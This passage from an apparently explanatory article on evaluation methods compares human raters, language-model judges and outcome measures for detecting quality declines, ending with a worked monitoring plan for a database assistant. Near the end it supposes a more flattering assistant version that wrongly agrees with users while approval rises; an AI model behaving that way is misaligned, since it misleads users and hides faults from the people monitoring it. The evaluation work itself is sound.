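| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The last column shows how many groups of systems had significantly different scores. The in-house reviewers used almost the same procedure as WMT's annotators, so most of the improvement probably came from the people and the time they took. At these median times, all 3,976 judgments would take WMT's annotators 38 hours, the in-house reviewers 163 hours and the translators 418 hours.

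All three groups agreed on which systems came sixth, seventh and last, so quick ratings were enough to find the worst systems. They were much less useful for telling the good ones apart. Popov and colleagues have no independent standard to show that the slower judgments were right, and their two new rankings differ near the top, where the in-house reviewers put the human translation third and the professionals put it first.

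WMT has also changed its methods. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that professional annotators marked errors in translations of texts chosen to be difficult. The system that led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair did considerably worse in the annotators' judgments. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see several translations of the same text at once. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the method, which also defines the scores. For example, a score of 85 or more means that the translation is complete and natural and needs little or no proofreading. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting dataset covers 48 systems and contains 561,481 marked errors.

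Even professionals often disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports how well different annotators' marks matched on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.51 for errors of any kind, 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Small declines may consist mostly of minor errors, so this disagreement makes such declines harder to detect. Marking errors in two translations side by side may help. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025) in which annotators agreed more when they did this.

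### Six methods at Fraunhofer

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, compared six ways of collecting judgments of chatbot-style answers. At Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, 20 people judged eight answers from four language models. Each person used one of four rating methods, and everyone also gave an interview and written comments. The researchers then estimated how many people each rating method would need to distinguish the four models.

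| Method | Average time | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes or no for each quality | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the others varied. Scores from 1 to 5 look cost-effective, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence for pairwise comparison. I wouldn't rely on the exact costs, because they come from only five people per method. The pairwise group also compared all 28 pairs of answers, while a team looking for a decline only has to compare new answers with old ones. And everyone in the scoring group rated all eight answers, so differences in how strictly people scored mostly cancelled out, as they do in pairwise comparison.

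In the interviews, nearly half of the participants also said they found it hard to judge whether a text was "honest", one of the qualities they had to rate. A team that collected only scores wouldn't know that its raters were unsure what the question meant. Participants rarely used the comment box until someone reminded them.

### Checking the raters

To notice when its raters change, a team can first have two reviewers judge some of the same outputs. If both score 100 outputs, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the team can estimate how much stricter one reviewer is to within about 0.2 points. It can then adjust for that difference, for instance with the many-facet Rasch model.

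The second step is to mix in old outputs and have reviewers rate them again without knowing which ones are old. This can reveal a drift that all the reviewers share, which the interviewing firm described earlier couldn't rule out. The calculation is

$$\text{change in quality} = \text{change in average for new outputs} - \text{change in average for re-rated outputs}$$

Suppose this month's outputs average 4.2, the same as last spring's. But when reviewers re-rate 200 of last spring's outputs, the average rises from 4.2 to 4.4. The reviewers have become 0.2 points more lenient, so quality has fallen by the same amount. If a reviewer's two ratings of an output typically differ by 0.8 points, the standard error of that 0.2-point shift is about 0.06. The old outputs must look like new ones, with no dates or outdated references, and reviewers shouldn't see them often enough to remember them.

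The third step is to take some outputs that experts have verified, add a known fault to each, and slip them in among the others. The share that reviewers fail to mark down is the miss rate. The team also needs verified outputs without added faults, to see how often reviewers report a problem that isn't there. Audio researchers use a similar check, discarding a listener's data if the listener scores the hidden original below 90 out of 100 (AudioLabs Erlangen, *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*).

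If reviewers catch a share c of the added faults and wrongly flag a share f of the clean outputs, then

$$\text{true share of faulty outputs} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{c - f}$$

Suppose reviewers flag 12% of outputs in March, when they catch 60% of added faults and wrongly flag 5% of clean outputs. About 13% of outputs are then faulty. In June they still flag 12% of all outputs and 5% of clean ones, but they catch only 40% of added faults, so the true share of faulty outputs has risen to 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same kind of error rates to correct the judgments of language models.

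This correction works only if the added faults are about as hard to notice as real ones. A team that added typing errors would learn little about whether reviewers notice a missing condition in a database command. The altered outputs should also go only to paid reviewers, since a real user might act on them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, used deliberate damage to test language models as judges. They altered good texts at the level of characters, words and sentences, often in a minor and a major version. The changes included typing errors, made-up names and reordered sentences. A model scored the original and the damaged text separately, without seeing them together. The researchers then tested whether the damaged texts scored lower and converted the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the damage made no difference) to a discernment score:

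$$D = \log_{0.05}(p)$$

A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 1, and 0.0025 gives a score of 2. Wang and colleagues report both the average score across types of damage and the lowest score, which is for the type the judge detects least well. But p-values also shrink as the number of texts grows, so a high score can mean that a judge reliably lowers its ratings by a tiny amount. A team should also look at how far the ratings fall. The same design would work with people, though Wang and colleagues tested only models.

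### Using AI to help people find errors

AI tools can mark possible errors for people to check. Almaghout and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues (2025) in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per passage with AI suggestions, compared with 0.5 without them. The suggestions also reduced the cost by 24%, because annotators could skip passages that seemed free of errors. More marks don't necessarily mean more real errors, since people may accept wrong suggestions. They may also check less carefully where the tool marked nothing. Mixing in outputs with known faults would show whether either problem occurs.

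Language models can also replace human raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether panels of models and crowdworkers could identify poor texts. The models did better overall, but the task was difficult for both. Panels of leading models matched the developers' careful judgments more closely than panels of cheaper models did.

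A model can look like a good or bad judge depending on whose ratings it is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one model's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The paper warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work, because they "measured something, consistently", though it may not have been what the experts had in mind. A team that checks its automatic judge against crowd ratings could therefore reject a good judge or approve a bad one.

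Automatic judges can also give scores so close to the maximum that they barely separate systems. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had a model score summaries for hallucination, with 10 meaning none. On three public datasets, every system averaged at least 9.97. As an alternative, they listed facts, questions and details from each document and checked which ones the summary kept. On a set of contracts, the share of key details that summaries kept ranged from 14% to 46% across eight models.

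The wider range doesn't necessarily make differences easier to detect, although Fahimi and colleagues treat it as better resolution. The judge's general score for completeness ranged only from 0.71 to 0.89, yet it put the eight models in nearly the same order as the detailed check. A narrow range is a problem only if noise is large compared with it. The near-perfect hallucination scores may also be partly correct, since a summary can leave out a great deal without inventing anything.

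The same judge also produced a false alarm when the systems had to summarise several documents in 100 words. Their hallucination scores dropped by about 5 points, but according to Fahimi and colleagues, the judge was counting missing details as false ones, and the summaries contained no more invented details than before.

Upgrading the model used as a judge can also create a false decline. *LLM Judges as Raters* compares 12 models that scored the same essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points, and all five version changes shifted the scores, by as much as 133 points. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100. Adjusting the new version's scores to match a set of human-scored essays reduced a false 133-point decline to almost nothing. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made the scores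 more stable but not more accurate.

### Measuring what happens afterwards

A team can use measures that don't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, such as whether code passes tests, how much people edit a draft before sending it, or whether they complete the task they started. It can also ask users for a rating later, once they have had time to find out whether the answer worked.

Each of these measures can mislead. Code can pass weak tests and still be wrong, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. People may edit a draft because their taste differs, or leave it alone because they didn't read it. Users whose task failed may not answer a survey a week later. But these faults differ from those of a thumbs up, so a decline that doesn't show up in one measure may show up in another. Popp and colleagues suggest comparing ratings with real outcomes, such as how widely people adopt an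 application, but leave this for future research.

Tests with known answers are especially efficient, because a team can run the same tasks on both versions of a model. Suppose 3% of all tasks succeed before an update and fail after it, while 1% do the reverse, so the success rate drops from 80% to 78%. If the team compares the results task by task, it needs about 780 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it used different tasks for each version, it would need about 6,500 for each.

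### A monitoring plan for one assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about databases and writes commands. It gives 200,000 responses a week, and users rate 1% of them. The company keeps an earlier version, which it knows to be good, as a fixed standard.

The company investigates when a result is at least three standard errors worse than the standard. Over a year of weekly and monthly checks, chance alone would trigger fewer than one false alarm on average. The table shows the smallest decline that each part would have an 80% chance of detecting in a single check.

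| Part of the plan | Sample | Decline it can detect | Kind of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | 2,000 a week, against 8,000 from a fixed period | 2.9 points, from 90% approval | Visible |
| Commands run on a test database | 1,000 fixed tasks a week | 2.4 points in success rate | Hidden, some visible |
| Prompts where the right answer is to disagree with the user | 500 fixed prompts a week | 5.4 points in correct disagreement | Pleasing |
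| Experts marking errors in old and new answers side by side | 600 pairs a month | 6.1 points in answers with a serious error | Hidden, some pleasing |
| Survey a week after use | 600 replies a month, against 1,800 from a fixed period | 6.5 points, from 85% success | Hidden, some pleasing |

The figures for the three comparisons with the earlier version assume that 4% of the tasks, 10% of the prompts and 15% of the experts' pairs give different results for the two versions. The company should replace these guesses with its own data. It should also send the fixed tasks through the same servers as users' requests, or it could miss faults like the ones Anthropic had in 2025.

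Each month the experts also rejudge 100 old pairs and judge 100 pairs in which one answer has an added fault. A second expert judges 100 of the ordinary pairs again. These checks bring the monthly total to 900 judgments, which take 150 hours at ten minutes each. If experts catch 60 of the 100 added faults, the margin of error on that rate is about 10 percentage points.

Suppose an update makes 5% of answers stop halfway, and approval of those answers falls from 90% to 20%. Overall approval drops by 3.5 points, and the thumbs ratings have about a 90% chance of detecting the drop in the first week.

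If the update instead removes a necessary condition from 5% of commands, and only a fifth of users notice before they rate, approval falls by 0.7 points. That drop would almost certainly be too small to detect in the thumbs ratings. The test database would almost certainly reveal the problem if the fixed tasks include enough of these commands. The experts probably wouldn't notice the change in a single month. If they catch 60% of these errors, the error rate they record would rise by only 3 points.

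If a more flattering version wrongly agrees with users on 35% of the disagreement prompts, up from 20%, the company will see the problem in that week's results even if approval rises. It should run the same prompts before release and hold back any version that fails, even one that users prefer in an A/B test.

A smaller company could start with the thumbs ratings and the two sets of fixed prompts, which are cheap to repeat. The experts are the most expensive part of the plan, but they can find faults that nobody thought to test for.
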